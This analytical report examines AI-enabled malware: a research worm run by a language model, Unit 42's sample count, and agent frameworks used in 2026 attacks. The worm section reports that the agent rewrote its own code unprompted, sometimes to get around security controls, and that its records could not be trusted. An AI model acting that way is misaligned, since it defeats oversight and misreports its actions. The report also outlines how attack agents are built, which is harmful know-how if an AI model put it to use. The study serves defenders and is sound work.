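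The researchers don't name the model, but it came out in 2025, fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory, and had no extra training for the task. Models of this size make many mistakes in long operations, such as repeating an attack that has already failed. The surrounding software, or harness, compensates by dividing the work into eight phases, from scanning the network to launching the new copy, and giving the model only the tools and information it needs for the current phase. In separate calls, the model draws up a plan, compares it with earlier failures, chooses an action and summarises the result.

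Ordinary code then checks whether the worm has the access it needs before letting it start the next phase. If an approach keeps failing, the harness makes the model try another. PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL had neither of these features. Copies of the worm also share stolen passwords and avoid attacking the same machine at the same time.

Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times, for seven days each time, in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The machines ran various versions of Linux and Windows and stood in for servers, office computers and internet-connected devices. No one helped the worm after its launch.

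| Step | Machines, average per run | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the planted vulnerability | 31.3 | 95% |
| Gained administrator access | 23.1 | 70% |
| Launched a new copy | 20.4 | 62% |

The worm took over 70% of the network, or 23.1 of 33 machines. The paper states that it exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure covers only machines with an identified vulnerability. The longest chains reached a seventh generation of copies.

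The worm reached these totals by retrying, since only 44% of its attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. In two thirds of the failures, the model had found the right flaw and chosen a suitable method but made a mistake carrying it out, such as a syntax error or a wrong setting in a hacking tool. The worm often retried from another copy with a fresh plan, but about ten machines per run were still uncompromised after a week. It did worst with web applications, Windows and attacks that required a stolen password.

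Once the worm had control of a machine, it launched a copy 88% of the time. Most of its ability to copy itself comes from human engineering. The model had kept making errors when it installed the software itself, so the researchers gave it prepared tools for packaging and starting the worm, and left it to solve the problems that came up.

Three of the flaws became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm looked up information about them while running and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three, the document it retrieved already contained public instructions for an exploit, so the result doesn't show that the model could develop one from a description of the flaw alone. It does show that the worm can quickly put new instructions to use, which matters because many organisations take weeks or months to install a fix.

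Several times, the agent changed its own code without being told to after an attack or a copy had failed, sometimes to get around security controls on the machine. The researchers had placed all containment outside the virtual machines, where the worm couldn't reach it. They also checked the infected machines independently, because they could no longer trust the worm's records.

The evidence that the worm can sustain itself is weaker than the evidence that it can spread. The researchers had only 30 GPUs, so in the main runs every copy used a shared pool of models outside the test network. In a separate test, the worm installed its model on a captured GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts. Spreading and installing the model each work separately, but nobody has yet shown them working together for a week. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the worm might spread more slowly if it had to start from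 a single model.

The network was also an easy target, because every machine had at least one planted vulnerability and none ran antivirus software, EDR or an active firewall. The researchers deliberately gave the worm no way to hide. Of the six levels of success, the worm reached portability in a laboratory, since it ran on many systems it had no prior knowledge of, but the experiment didn't test survival. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also finds stronger evidence for the worm's "autonomous adaptation than for covert operation". It adds that dividing a network into separate zones, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and installing fixes would all still interrupt the spread.

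David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto who wasn't directly involved, called the work a "wake-up call" in Mogensen's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (2026). Lie thought defenders could use the same kind of AI to find and fix weaknesses first. Another study from the spring, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), makes the worm's results more credible. In its tests, open-weight models also broke into simple targets and copied themselves, and the strongest commercial models did so much more often.

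In April 2026, two months before the worm became public, Hutchins told Scholes that language models could not truly reason and that fully autonomous malware would need a system that someone had to build first. The worm fits the second claim, since its makers put a great deal of work into the harness. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the results, because the worm chose and revised attacks on unfamiliar machines for a week without human direction.

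The worm also depends on hardware instead of a provider. It needs a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, which is common in data centres but rare in offices. Five of the 33 test machines stood in for GPU hosts, and copies on the other 28 had to send their requests elsewhere. In a company with no such hardware, the worm would need to connect to an infected GPU machine outside the company. Defenders could look for that traffic and block it, much as they could with calls to Gemini.

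## Unit 42's count of 405 AI-linked samples and how few reached a victim

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) is the main attempt to measure how often AI-linked malware reaches anyone's computer, which individual cases such as PROMPTSTEAL and VoidLink don't show. Unit 42 is the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, a security company whose software runs on customers' computers and reports what it finds there. The group collected 405 malware samples with some link to AI and searched those reports for them. Twelve samples, or 3.0%, had appeared on a customer's computer, and the company's products had blocked them.

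### How the count worked

The samples came from Palo Alto Networks' own sandbox, VirusTotal and published research. Unit 42 included a file if AI was part of how it worked, how it reached people or merely how it was branded, so the collection ranged from ransomware run by a language model to cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename. The researchers identified each sample by its hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, so their search could find only exact copies.

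| Records searched | Period | Samples found |
|---|---|---|
| Protected computers, without test accounts | December 2024 to June 2025 | 12 (3.0%) |
| Files that firewalls and protected computers sent to the sandbox | June 2024 to June 2025 | About 15 to 20 (about 4%) |
| Security alerts for the samples found on computers | Not stated | 12 of 12 |

Unit 42 concluded that about 97% of the samples exist only in research collections, sandboxes and testing platforms. This claim is too strong, because Unit 42 can't see the computers of people who use other companies' products, and a few more samples turned up in the sandbox records than on computers. Elsewhere, Unit 42 writes more carefully that it found no evidence of these samples reaching a customer. SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* repeated the stronger claim.

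The largest group of missing samples was proofs of concept and research code. Some of the ransomware, for example, demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover money. Other programs attacked only the computer they ran on or a private network, and often a university or security company had uploaded the file once. Another group came from organisations testing their own defences, which submitted the same publicly known sample several times in quick succession. The rest was ordinary malware that used the name of an AI product. It can harm people who download it, but it does not show how well models write malware. Unit 42 did not publish the size of each group.

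It also listed detailed debugging messages as typical of research code and as something no working attacker would leave in. VoidLink is a counterexample, since its implant logs its actions at length and attackers have used the framework on victims' machines.

### How many of the twelve a model helped to write

Unit 42 reports seven variants of the FunkSec ransomware in its text but lists eight in its table of the twelve files. Eight is probably right, because the other four files then bring the total to twelve. All eight also appear in Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025), an earlier investigation of the group. Unit 42 dates the seven variants to 1–6 January 2025, so the eighth may fall just outside those dates.

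| Files | Malware | Probable role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | FunkSec ransomware | Helped write the ransomware |
| 1 | Recipe Lister, a recipe program with a hidden backdoor | Wrote much of the program |
| 2 | Oyster backdoor | Wrote scripts used to deliver it |
| 1 | Rhadamanthys information stealer | Wrote scripts used to deliver it |

Symantec's *Growing Number of Threats Leveraging AI*, from July 2024, lists the Oyster and Rhadamanthys files and describes phishing emails whose attachments ran a script that fetched the malware. A language model probably wrote the scripts. Each function had a tidy comment above it in accurate English, and Symantec got a similar script from ChatGPT with a few simple requests. Symantec did not suggest that a model had written the malware itself. If the aim was to find AI-written code, then Unit 42 counted the wrong file in these three cases.

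Unit 42 lists one of the Oyster files as a separate family, "COM hijacking DLL", named after the technique the file uses to keep running. Symantec identifies the same file as Oyster, so the twelve samples probably belong to four families rather than five. Unit 42 included the file because it arrived alongside AI-branded lures.

Recipe Lister is a better example of AI-written malware. It does download recipes, but they contain hidden commands from the attackers. G DATA (2025), a German antivirus company, examined the same file and found orderly code with comments throughout, including accurate ones where the program decodes the hidden commands. A human malware author would be unlikely to help analysts this way, whereas a model adds such comments by default. G DATA considered this a strong sign of AI authorship but not proof.

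At most nine of the 405 samples (2.2%) were therefore both probably AI-written and present on a customer's computer. They come from only two projects, FunkSec and Recipe Lister. There is also no sign that any of the twelve used a model while running, although the collection included malware that does.

### FunkSec

FunkSec appeared in late 2024 and claimed more than 85 victims in December, more than any other ransomware group that month. It stole data and encrypted files, and sometimes demanded ransoms as low as $10,000. Check Point Research doubted many of the claims because some of the data the group published came from earlier leaks by political hackers. One prominent member had asked on a forum what hackers do with leaked data. The ransomware's author was probably an inexperienced programmer in Algeria.

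The evidence that the group used AI is fairly good. The comments in its public scripts were in perfect English, while its members wrote very basic English elsewhere, and the ransomware's source code had similar comments. The group also linked the ransomware to AI in its messages and released a chatbot for malicious work. It said AI contributed only about 20% of its operations, according to Zezula (2025) in *Decrypted*.

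The program was crude. Check Point Research found that it repeatedly called functions that ransomware normally calls once, and that it called one folder-encryption routine from five places. When the group advertised version 1.5, only three antivirus engines on VirusTotal detected it. The low detection count means little, because Zezula, a malware researcher at Avast's parent company Gen, found that the samples "mostly fail to work". Some depended on downloading a wallpaper image from a public website. Avast developed a decryptor and released it for free after the group became inactive.

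FunkSec's reputation also owes little to its AI-assisted ransomware, which most of its claimed attacks probably didn't involve. Zezula counted 113 victims on the group's website, the last in March 2025. More than 85 of them, about three quarters, date from December 2024, but the first known working copy of the ransomware reached VirusTotal only on 31 December. The group may have had earlier copies, since part of the source code appeared on 15 December, but Zezula thinks it began by stealing data and demanding money, and added encryption later.

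Unit 42 thought that seven builds in six days suggested AI assistance, but this is weak evidence by itself, because a programmer can produce several builds in a day by changing a few lines. All eight compiled FunkSec files on Check Point Research's public list turned up on customers' computers. An attacker would normally use one or two builds on a victim, while someone testing defences might well run the whole list. Unit 42 excluded test accounts and judged all eight to be genuine attacks, but outsiders can't check this because it didn't publish how many organisations or computers were involved.

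### What the 3% can bear

A share as low as 3% may be normal, because no single company sees more than a small part of the world's malware. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) compared a year of VirusTotal files with a large security company's records from tens of millions of Windows computers. Only 1.8% of the files flagged by at least one antivirus engine also appeared in the company's records, as did 1.2% of those flagged by at least four.

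These figures don't show that AI-linked malware reaches people more often than other malware. VirusTotal receives millions of near-identical copies of self-replicating viruses and worms, which lowers the overlap, while Unit 42 drew partly on published reports, which favour malware found in an attack. The 3% doesn't show that AI-linked malware reaches people less often either, because there is no comparison group of ordinary malware collected and searched in the same way. SecurityWeek's headline, that AI speeds up malware development but not its success rate, goes further than the data.

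An even bigger problem is that the endpoint records end in June 2025, 14 months before publication, and Unit 42 didn't report when it collected the samples or when they first appeared. Any sample created after June 2025 could not appear in those records. If half of the 405 samples date from after June 2025, the share that reached a computer is 12 out of about 203, or 5.9%. If three quarters do, it is about 12%. The records also end too early to include PROMPTSTEAL, which Ukraine's response team found on 10 July 2025, VoidLink, and the AI-written code that investigators found in attacks during 2026. Recipe Lister's wider family kept spreading too, and Trend Micro's *EvilAI Operators Use AI-Generated Code and Fake Apps for Far-Reaching Attacks* reported more than 100 cases in one week from late August 2025.

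The collection could include only malware that somebody had already linked to AI. Researchers usually disclose that they used AI, but criminals have no reason to. Symantec's *Arms Race* notes that it is often difficult to tell whether a model produced something, and VoidLink's first analysts missed that AI had been used. Suppose that researchers and criminals each make 500 programs with AI, and analysts recognise all of the researchers' programs but only 5% of the criminals'. The collection would contain 500 research programs and 25 criminal ones, so it would look 95% harmless even though criminals made half of all the programs. The real collection very likely underrepresents criminals' programs too.

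Searching by hash adds to the undercount. In the Madrid and Naples experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a different payload each time, so searching for one payload's hash would have missed the other 199. If attackers generated a new payload for every victim, each file would appear on one computer at most, and a collection drawn mainly from VirusTotal might contain none of them. When van Liebergen and colleagues looked up a million of the security company's malicious files that were missing from their VirusTotal data, 89% had never been on VirusTotal. *An Analysis of Malware Trends in Enterprise Networks* (2019) found a much smaller gap, with almost one in five malicious samples from company networks missing from VirusTotal, but it used only 2,763 files.

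Unit 42's 405 samples are far from a complete collection of the known ones. Rubrik Zero Labs' *The Evolving Threat Landscape* found more than 1,000 malicious programs on VirusTotal that contact language models, though some used AI only as a lure. Cisco Talos used a narrower definition and found far fewer. Counts of AI malware therefore depend heavily on who is counting and what they include.

Palo Alto Networks sells the products that detected the samples. Unit 42's main finding, that most of the samples never reached a customer, at least doesn't exaggerate the threat, and neither do Netskope's low scores. Its claim that existing products stop all of this malware deserves more caution. The result is not completely circular, because the software also records files that don't trigger an alert, so a known sample that the products missed should still have appeared in the data. But the 405 couldn't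 include malware that nobody had identified by the time of the study.

Eleven of the twelve samples were also publicly known for all or most of the period the endpoint records cover, so any decent security product should have caught them. Symantec had published the hashes of the Oyster and Rhadamanthys files months before the records begin, and Check Point Research published those of FunkSec on 10 January 2025. Recipe Lister is the only one of the twelve that provides much evidence about new malware. According to G DATA, it went undetected on VirusTotal for six weeks. Van Liebergen and colleagues found that only about 0.3% of new files start with no detections and are later flagged by four or more engines, and that half of these are flagged within a week.

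Up to mid-2025, one large security company saw two probably AI-written programs among the known samples on its customers' computers, and stopped both. This modest finding is useful evidence against treating the number of samples on VirusTotal as the number of attacks. It doesn't support Unit 42's statement that malware authors have "not to date" managed to use AI to deploy malware against defended targets, if "to date" means August 2026. In mid-2026, Andy Piazza, who directs threat intelligence at Unit 42, thought that AI-assisted attacks did not yet require organisations to redesign their defences, but that the first signs of adoption were emerging.

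### Whether code was ever the main obstacle

Unit 42 explains the small number by arguing that AI makes malware easier to create but hasn't solved the problem of getting it to work against a defended target. Many security researchers argue more broadly that writing code was never what limited cybercrime, so AI that writes code won't change it much. Attackers still have to get into a network, deliver the malware, avoid detection and turn the result into money.

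Malware was already plentiful before ChatGPT. In late 2021, VirusTotal received about a million new files a day, and van Liebergen and colleagues found that at least four antivirus engines flagged 41% of them when first scanned. That is roughly 420,000 new malicious files a day, most of them variants of known families. AI-written malware therefore competes with ready-made tools that already work, which may be why FunkSec's home-made ransomware added so little to its business.

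The limit can be put as a formula. If writing code takes a share f of the work in an attack, and AI makes that part s times faster, the whole attack becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

times faster. If code is 20% of the work, making it ten times faster speeds up the attack by a factor of only 1.22. Even instant code would give a factor of 1.25, or one extra attack for every four.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of how criminals use AI, supports this. It concludes that AI had not widely disrupted the market for technical skill in cybercrime by the end of 2025. Criminals, largely those who already had skills, mostly used AI in place of copying code from websites, checking for errors and looking up commands. Beginners got little out of AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. The study found that AI had more effect in automating the logistics of large, low-profit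 schemes. It also suggests that layoffs of legitimate programmers could eventually have the largest effect, by pushing some of them into crime.

The argument is weaker than it seems, though, because much of the work it treats as separate from coding also involves writing code. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) lists the bottlenecks for malware as development, evasion, delivery and persistence, and describes ways AI could help with the first three. The scripts Symantec found were delivery code. A model that wrote only such scripts would still help with delivery, supposedly one of the harder parts, even though the payload would be unchanged.

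Recipe Lister is the best example of this. G DATA argues that language models have brought back the classical Trojan horse, a useful program with malware built into it. Attackers used to hide old malware inside a tool that disguised it, because writing a new program each time was too much work. A language model can write a useful program, build a convincing website for it and fill both with content, and the new code doesn't match any existing signature. Recipe Lister spread further than any other sample, reaching more than 50 organisations and setting off about 9,600 alerts. AI had probably helped with delivery and evasion, which are the real obstacles according to the argument. Palo Alto Networks' software stopped it, but not everyone has such software.

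Unit 42 instead treats the case as evidence that AI brands are an effective lure. It calls Recipe Lister a "trojanized AI application", but describes it as a program for finding recipes, and the name doesn't mention AI. People more likely downloaded it to find recipes.

The formula also assumes that AI speeds up only the coding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds extensive evidence that AI can support attackers at several steps, starting with finding targets. If AI makes coding ten times faster and everything else twice as fast, an attack in which coding is 20% of the work becomes 2.4 times faster, and more than two thirds of the time saved comes from the other steps. Breaking into systems may also be getting easier, since Sperisen and colleagues' coding agent broke into its test systems with instructions that contained almost no expertise.

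Skill affects what attackers can do as well as how fast they can do it. Someone who can neither write malware nor find a ready-made tool for a particular job can't do that job at all, and Unit 42 itself wrote in March 2026 that AI enables less skilled attackers to create functional malware. VoidLink suggests that a capable developer can now build a custom framework that would previously have needed a team. Neither change would necessarily add many victims to a count like Unit 42's, because attackers tend to use custom tools against a few chosen targets.

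The bottleneck argument is therefore a good reason not to expect a wave of attacks just because models write more and better malware. But it doesn't justify concluding that AI makes little difference to attacks overall, and its best evidence is about criminals before 2026.

### Whether AI-written malware still behaves like malware

Unit 42 writes that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes". If so, behavioural detection should work as well as before, because the malware still has to do the same harmful things, as the rewritten scripts did in the experiment by Roedig and colleagues. G DATA recommends relying on behaviour and context rather than signatures. Some AI features in malware do nothing. The malware examined in March included three similar information stealers connected to GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Unit 42 called their AI features illusory.

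However, the twelve samples are weak evidence for a general rule. Eleven were known files, and the detection of Recipe Lister depended only partly on what the program did. Its valid-looking digital signature at first kept static detection from flagging it. Unit 42 says "behavioral analytics" detected that few of a customer's programs came from the same signer and that the file's contents looked packed or encrypted. A product could check both without running the file. A sandbox verdict, reached by running the program, triggered the block. The case is therefore better evidence for combining several methods than for behavioural detection alone.

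Useful software with a hidden backdoor is also harder to judge by its behaviour, since most of what it does is legitimate. G DATA thinks behaviour can still reveal the malicious part, for instance when a program schedules itself to start at random times several times a day. But detectors may need adjusting, since in *MalGEN* simple detectors trained on the behaviour of ordinary malware were noticeably worse at recognising model-written programs.

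By definition, the rule doesn't hold for malware that consults a model while it runs. PROMPTSPY taps wherever Gemini directs it, and Unit 42's March article describes a dropper, a program that installs other malware, that uses a model to assess the computer before deciding whether to continue. On a machine that looks like a sandbox, such a program might do nothing suspicious. Malware has long used fixed rules to check for sandboxes, so this kind of evasion isn't new, but a model could consider clues that a fixed list would miss. None of the twelve samples provided a test of whether existing products can cope with that.

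## AI-written code found in attacks during 2026

Unit 42's endpoint records end in June 2025, so the evidence for 2026 comes from separate investigations. Security companies recovered several pieces of AI-written code from real attacks in 2026. Most of it was simple and did jobs that existing tools already did well. By the autumn, investigators were also finding agents that carried out whole stages of an intrusion. These agents are a more serious challenge to the argument that steps other than coding hold attackers back.

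### A network-mapping script and a backdoor

On 3 June, an attacker logged in to an organisation's Windows server with stolen credentials and, within minutes, ran a script in PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows. Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes how the security company rebuilt the script from the server's logs. The script mapped the organisation's Active Directory, the database of a Windows network's users, computers and permissions. It saved the results as spreadsheets, zipped them and created a web page showing how well the mapping had gone.

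The script's title included the phrases "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED". Huntress infers that the attacker had pasted error messages back into a chatbot until the code ran, which would be a manual version of the repair loop in the Madrid and Naples experiment. The script also tried five methods in turn to find the domain controller, the server that runs the directory. A human programmer would normally pick one or two. The fifth method was an example server name that nobody had replaced with a real one, but this probably did no harm because the script used the name only if the other four methods failed.

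About half an hour later, the attacker started a legitimate program for copying files to and from Amazon's cloud storage, then searched for more shared folders with SharpShares, a known hacking tool. Huntress implies that data left the network but doesn't say how much. The attack seems to have succeeded, but AI contributed little to it, because free tools such as SharpHound already map Active Directory. The new script's advantage was that no security product had a signature for it. The attacker can't have been very concerned about signatures, though, because they used SharpShares soon afterwards.

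*Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* (Mascellino, 2026) follows Huntress in calling the script malware and repeats its description of such tools as "highly capable, evasive". That description fits this script badly, since Huntress also found the script noisy and saw no attempt to hide what it did. Huntress' judgement that "AI isn't changing the game" in this incident fits its evidence better.

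A second PowerShell program, a backdoor called Slopoly, gave attackers continuing control of a server. *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* reports that IBM's X-Force security researchers found it in early 2026, during a ransomware attack by a criminal group they call Hive0163. Slopoly sends basic details about the computer to the attackers' server every 30 seconds, asks for a new command every 50 seconds, runs whatever it receives and returns the result. X-Force judged it fully functional but "mediocre at best".

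The code had the extensive comments, error handling and accurate variable names typical of model output. A comment called the program "polymorphic", although it can't change its own code while running. A function apparently meant to vary the timing of the program's messages, which would make them harder for defenders to notice, was never connected to the rest of the code. The variable names suggest that the model had identified the purpose as malicious, in which case any safeguards had failed. IBM X-Force guessed from the code's quality that the model was not an advanced one, but this is weak evidence because a strong model can also write mediocre code in response to a vague request.

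Slopoly helped the attackers keep access to the server for more than a week, but they may not have needed it. They got in by tricking someone into running a malicious command, and they had installed other backdoors before they added Slopoly late in the attack. IBM X-Force couldn't recover any of the commands sent through it and thinks the group was testing it in a real attack. Unlike FunkSec, Hive0163 already had several backdoors of its own, so AI didn't give it an ability it lacked. The likely benefit was speed. IBM X-Force says that AI lets attackers build such programs in a fraction of the usual time, which is plausible, but it had no record of how long Slopoly took to build. According to IT Brew (2026), another member of the team called the code's mediocrity "likely temporary".

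### Filler code in attacks on Ukraine

Suspected Russian groups have used language models to hide malicious code among harmless code. In its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that attackers used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain large blocks of model-written code that do nothing for the attack. LONGSTREAM, which downloads other malware, checks 32 times whether the computer's clock is set to daylight saving time. CANFAIL has comments that label certain blocks as unused, so anyone who reads the source can identify those blocks as filler.

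Malware authors padded their programs with junk code long before language models existed. A model can make the junk code coherent, so a file looks more like an ordinary administrative script, and can produce as much of it as the attacker wants. This might hinder a static scanner or slow down an analyst, but it shouldn't affect behavioural detection much. Google's account of the two programs gives no detection rates or attack outcomes, so it is unknown how much the junk code helped the attackers.

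In August, the Russian security company Kaspersky announced that models can generate substantial parts of malicious programs. Gadget's *AI advances malware threat* (2026) reports that the company gave FunkSec and RevengeHotels as examples. In RevengeHotels, a 2025 campaign, attackers used models to write some of the code that infected computers and downloaded further malware. Neither example was new in 2026. Kaspersky also said it had blocked 5.7 million web-based attacks in South Africa in the first half of the year, but that figure covers online threats of every kind. The announcement supports the claim that criminals use models for parts of their malware, but it doesn't show that they did so more often in 2026.

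### The exploit that Google attributed to AI

The May report also described attackers who had a zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI, the first such case it had found. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. This one was a Python script that skipped the second step of a two-step login in a popular web-based tool for administering computers. Prominent criminal groups were planning to use it against many targets at once. Google alerted the maker and thinks it may have stopped the operation before it began.

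This code is an exploit, not a payload, so it is weak evidence of how well models write malware. It is more relevant to the bottleneck argument because it would have helped the attackers break in, although they still needed a valid username and password to use it.

Google has "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The script contained tutorial-style comments, detailed help menus and a severity score that the model had made up. These are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the code. Google credits the model with the discovery because the flaw came from the developer's mistaken assumption about what to trust. Automated scanners tend to miss such mistakes and language models are fairly good at spotting them, but human reviewers find them too.

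It matters whether the model found the flaw or only wrote the script, because finding the flaw was probably harder. If the model found it, AI supplied skill that the criminals might otherwise have had to buy, rather than just saving them some programming.

Google reported that government-backed groups were also working on exploits, with more emphasis on scale. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google considered this much work impractical without AI.

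### How reliable the signs of AI authorship are

In all these attacks, investigators inferred AI's role at least partly from the style of the code.

| Code | Most telling sign | Investigators' confidence | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network-mapping script | "Fully fixed" title and an example name left in | "Undeniably" AI-generated | Ran; attacker probably stole data |
| Slopoly | Claims a feature it lacks | "Likely" | Helped keep access for over a week |
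| CANFAIL | Comments that identify the filler | Stated as fact | Not reported |
| LONGSTREAM | Pointless, repetitive filler | "Likely" | Not reported |
| Login exploit | Made-up severity score | "High confidence" | Google may have stopped it before use |

Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, describes the usual signs of AI-written malware in an interview, *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026). Scripts have identically formatted comments for every function, sometimes with emojis, and log messages are uniform and correctly spelled. Kaye warns that some human-written code has the same features. Compiling a program removes its comments, and deliberately disguising the code can hide many of the other signs. Investigators are therefore more likely to spot AI in scripts than in compiled programs, which may partly explain why PowerShell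 and Python appear so often in these cases.

Kaye also points out that leftover placeholder names were common in malware before language models, because programmers copied example code from the internet without changing it. Huntress called the unedited server name its most glaring evidence, but by itself it shows only that someone copied code carelessly. The "fully fixed" title is more distinctive because it fits a long exchange with a chatbot.

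The strength of a sign also depends on how much malicious code models write in the first place. Let r be the share of malicious scripts that models write, a the chance that a model-written script shows the sign, and h the chance that a human-written one does. The probability that a script with the sign came from a model is then

a·r ÷ (a·r + h·(1 − r)).

In an invented example, a sign of AI authorship appears in 80% of model-written scripts and 5% of human-written ones. If models write 20% of all malicious scripts, a script with the sign has an 80% chance of being model-written. If they write only 2%, the chance is about 25%. Because so many programmers now use AI, the same signs are probably more reliable than they were in 2023. Neither Huntress nor IBM X-Force tested its signs on scripts whose authorship was known.

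Signs of AI authorship often have the same cause, so finding several together adds less certainty than if they were independent. A careful programmer who writes thorough comments probably also writes clear log messages and handles errors properly. Mistakes typical of models, such as the invented severity score and Slopoly's false description as polymorphic, are better evidence because careful people rarely make them. The attributions of the mapping script, Slopoly and the login exploit are therefore all probably right, but none of them shows how much of the work a person did.

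Investigators have better evidence when attackers leave a server open, as VoidLink's developer did. An exposed server may hold an agent's instructions, its settings and the keys for its AI services. Most of what is known about one framework described in Google's November report comes from such a server.

### Credential theft in under six hours

In February, Google wrote that attackers were "beginning to show interest" in building agents to help develop malware and tools. On 8 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had used agents in an intrusion in the second quarter of 2026.

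According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), an attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions into a framework of several agents. The agents scanned other organisations' systems for weaknesses and collected passwords and keys. Without help, they fixed errors as they arose and switched between internet addresses. The traffic came from the first victim's addresses, so it looked legitimate. In less than six hours, the attacker had thousands of third-party credentials.

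The attackers probably broke into the first organisation before setting up the agents, so the agents didn't have to find a way in. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* opens by saying that the attackers used agents for the first break-in as well, but its own later description and the other accounts put the break-in before the agents were set up.

The six hours cover planning, building and running the campaign, but probably not writing the playbooks (the agents' instruction files), because these were ready beforehand. CyberInsider reports that Google thought the campaign was significant for its speed and independence rather than for any new hacking technique. The theft succeeded, but it isn't clear from the accounts whether the thieves managed to use or sell what they took.

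Google also found an attacker's server running a platform called "Recon", which agents used to gather information about targets. Recon later had a dashboard for sorting and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. Automating the check for which credentials still work saves attackers some manual effort between stealing them and using them.

Some attackers have started to run models on their victims' systems. Google linked suspected activity of this kind to UNC6508, a group with alleged ties to China. The group placed open-weight models in cloud systems it had broken into, which kept its prompts away from the companies that monitor commercial AI services. In April, another attacker used a leaked access token to rent powerful GPUs at a victim's expense. The research worm by Guan and colleagues depended on captured GPUs, and these cases suggest that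 real attackers can get them. But nobody has reported either attacker's models spreading from machine to machine.

A China-linked espionage group used Gemini to design an agent that would scan networks by itself, but Google disabled the group's assets while it was still trying to build the agent. SiliconANGLE reports that Google had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets. CyberInsider reports the narrower claim that Google had seen no attack in which AI both discovered and exploited an unknown flaw without human help.

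### A framework that attacked newly patched flaws

Two months later, on 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group published the report "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". The main new case was exploit_agent, a framework of several agents connected to both commercial and locally run models. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) explains that the framework compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security patch to find roughly where the flaw was. A model then works out what the flaw is, writes an exploit and launches it against sites that may not have installed the patch. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the whole sequence "without a human in the loop".

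Turning a security patch into an exploit suits a language model better than most parts of an attack. The patch narrows the search to a few changed lines, and the code of many web applications is public, so an attacker can practise on a copy. The result is fairly easy to check, since the exploit either gives access or doesn't. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to aim models at patched flaws than at unknown ones.

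Google found exploit_agent's server exposed, which is strong evidence that the framework existed and that someone intended to use it. It is less clear whether it succeeded. The server held data stolen from victims, but that data could have come from separate scripts on the same server, which guessed passwords and installed web shells (small programs that give remote control of a website). A comment in Russian said the AI keys were for an "exploit_agent pilot", which suggests that the operator was still testing the system. The victims were mostly French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google hasn't said how many of them the framework broke into by itself.

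Another comment in the settings file had an instruction for the operator to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat". It reads like a chatbot's advice to its user, so a model may have written part of the framework as well as the exploits. This is the same kind of evidence as Huntress' "fully fixed" title, and about as reliable.

The framework also demonstrates less capability than an agent that finds unknown flaws would. Owners can protect themselves from exploit_agent by installing the patch before it attacks. If CyberInsider's narrower account of the September report is right, Google said then that end-to-end use of unknown flaws was missing, and it still hasn't reported any.

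AI seems to be reducing the time owners have to patch. Riley describes two flaws in PaperCut's print management software that attackers were exploiting in late August, before the flaws were disclosed. Within a day of disclosure, researchers had used language models to write working exploits. Four days after disclosure, the security company GreyNoise saw a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations and probably used exploits written with AI. In one case, the attackers gained administrator control of the network within minutes. But the first attackers didn't need the public details, and AI probably helped others catch up with them.

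Markovic reports that Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The count doesn't show whether AI wrote the exploits, and some of the increase may come from defenders discovering more attacks as they use AI to find flaws. Google also complained of a flood of model-written exploits that don't work, though their creators claim they do. These can waste defenders' time.

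### ARTEX and other ready-made agents

Most attackers can download a framework instead of building one. ARTEX, which appeared on GitHub in July 2026, is an open-source tool for penetration testing, in which organisations hire people to break into their systems and find weaknesses. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and agents turn it into commands, using whichever commercial or open-weight model the user connects. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) reports that criminals and other attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August.

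The FBI names two large cases. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions led to the theft of personal information about some 67,000 people. Another attack affected customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service and gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. In some intrusions, the attackers gained high-level access less than three hours after choosing a target. Because these attacks succeeded, they are better evidence of harm than any of the AI-written scripts.

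The ARTEX attacks are much weaker evidence about how well models write malware. Once inside a network, the attackers using ARTEX installed existing open-source programs for remote control, along with web shells. The FBI doesn't report that agents wrote an advanced payload. This supports the view that ready-made malware is good enough for many attacks. It also means ARTEX could do serious damage even if the models it used were poor at writing malware.

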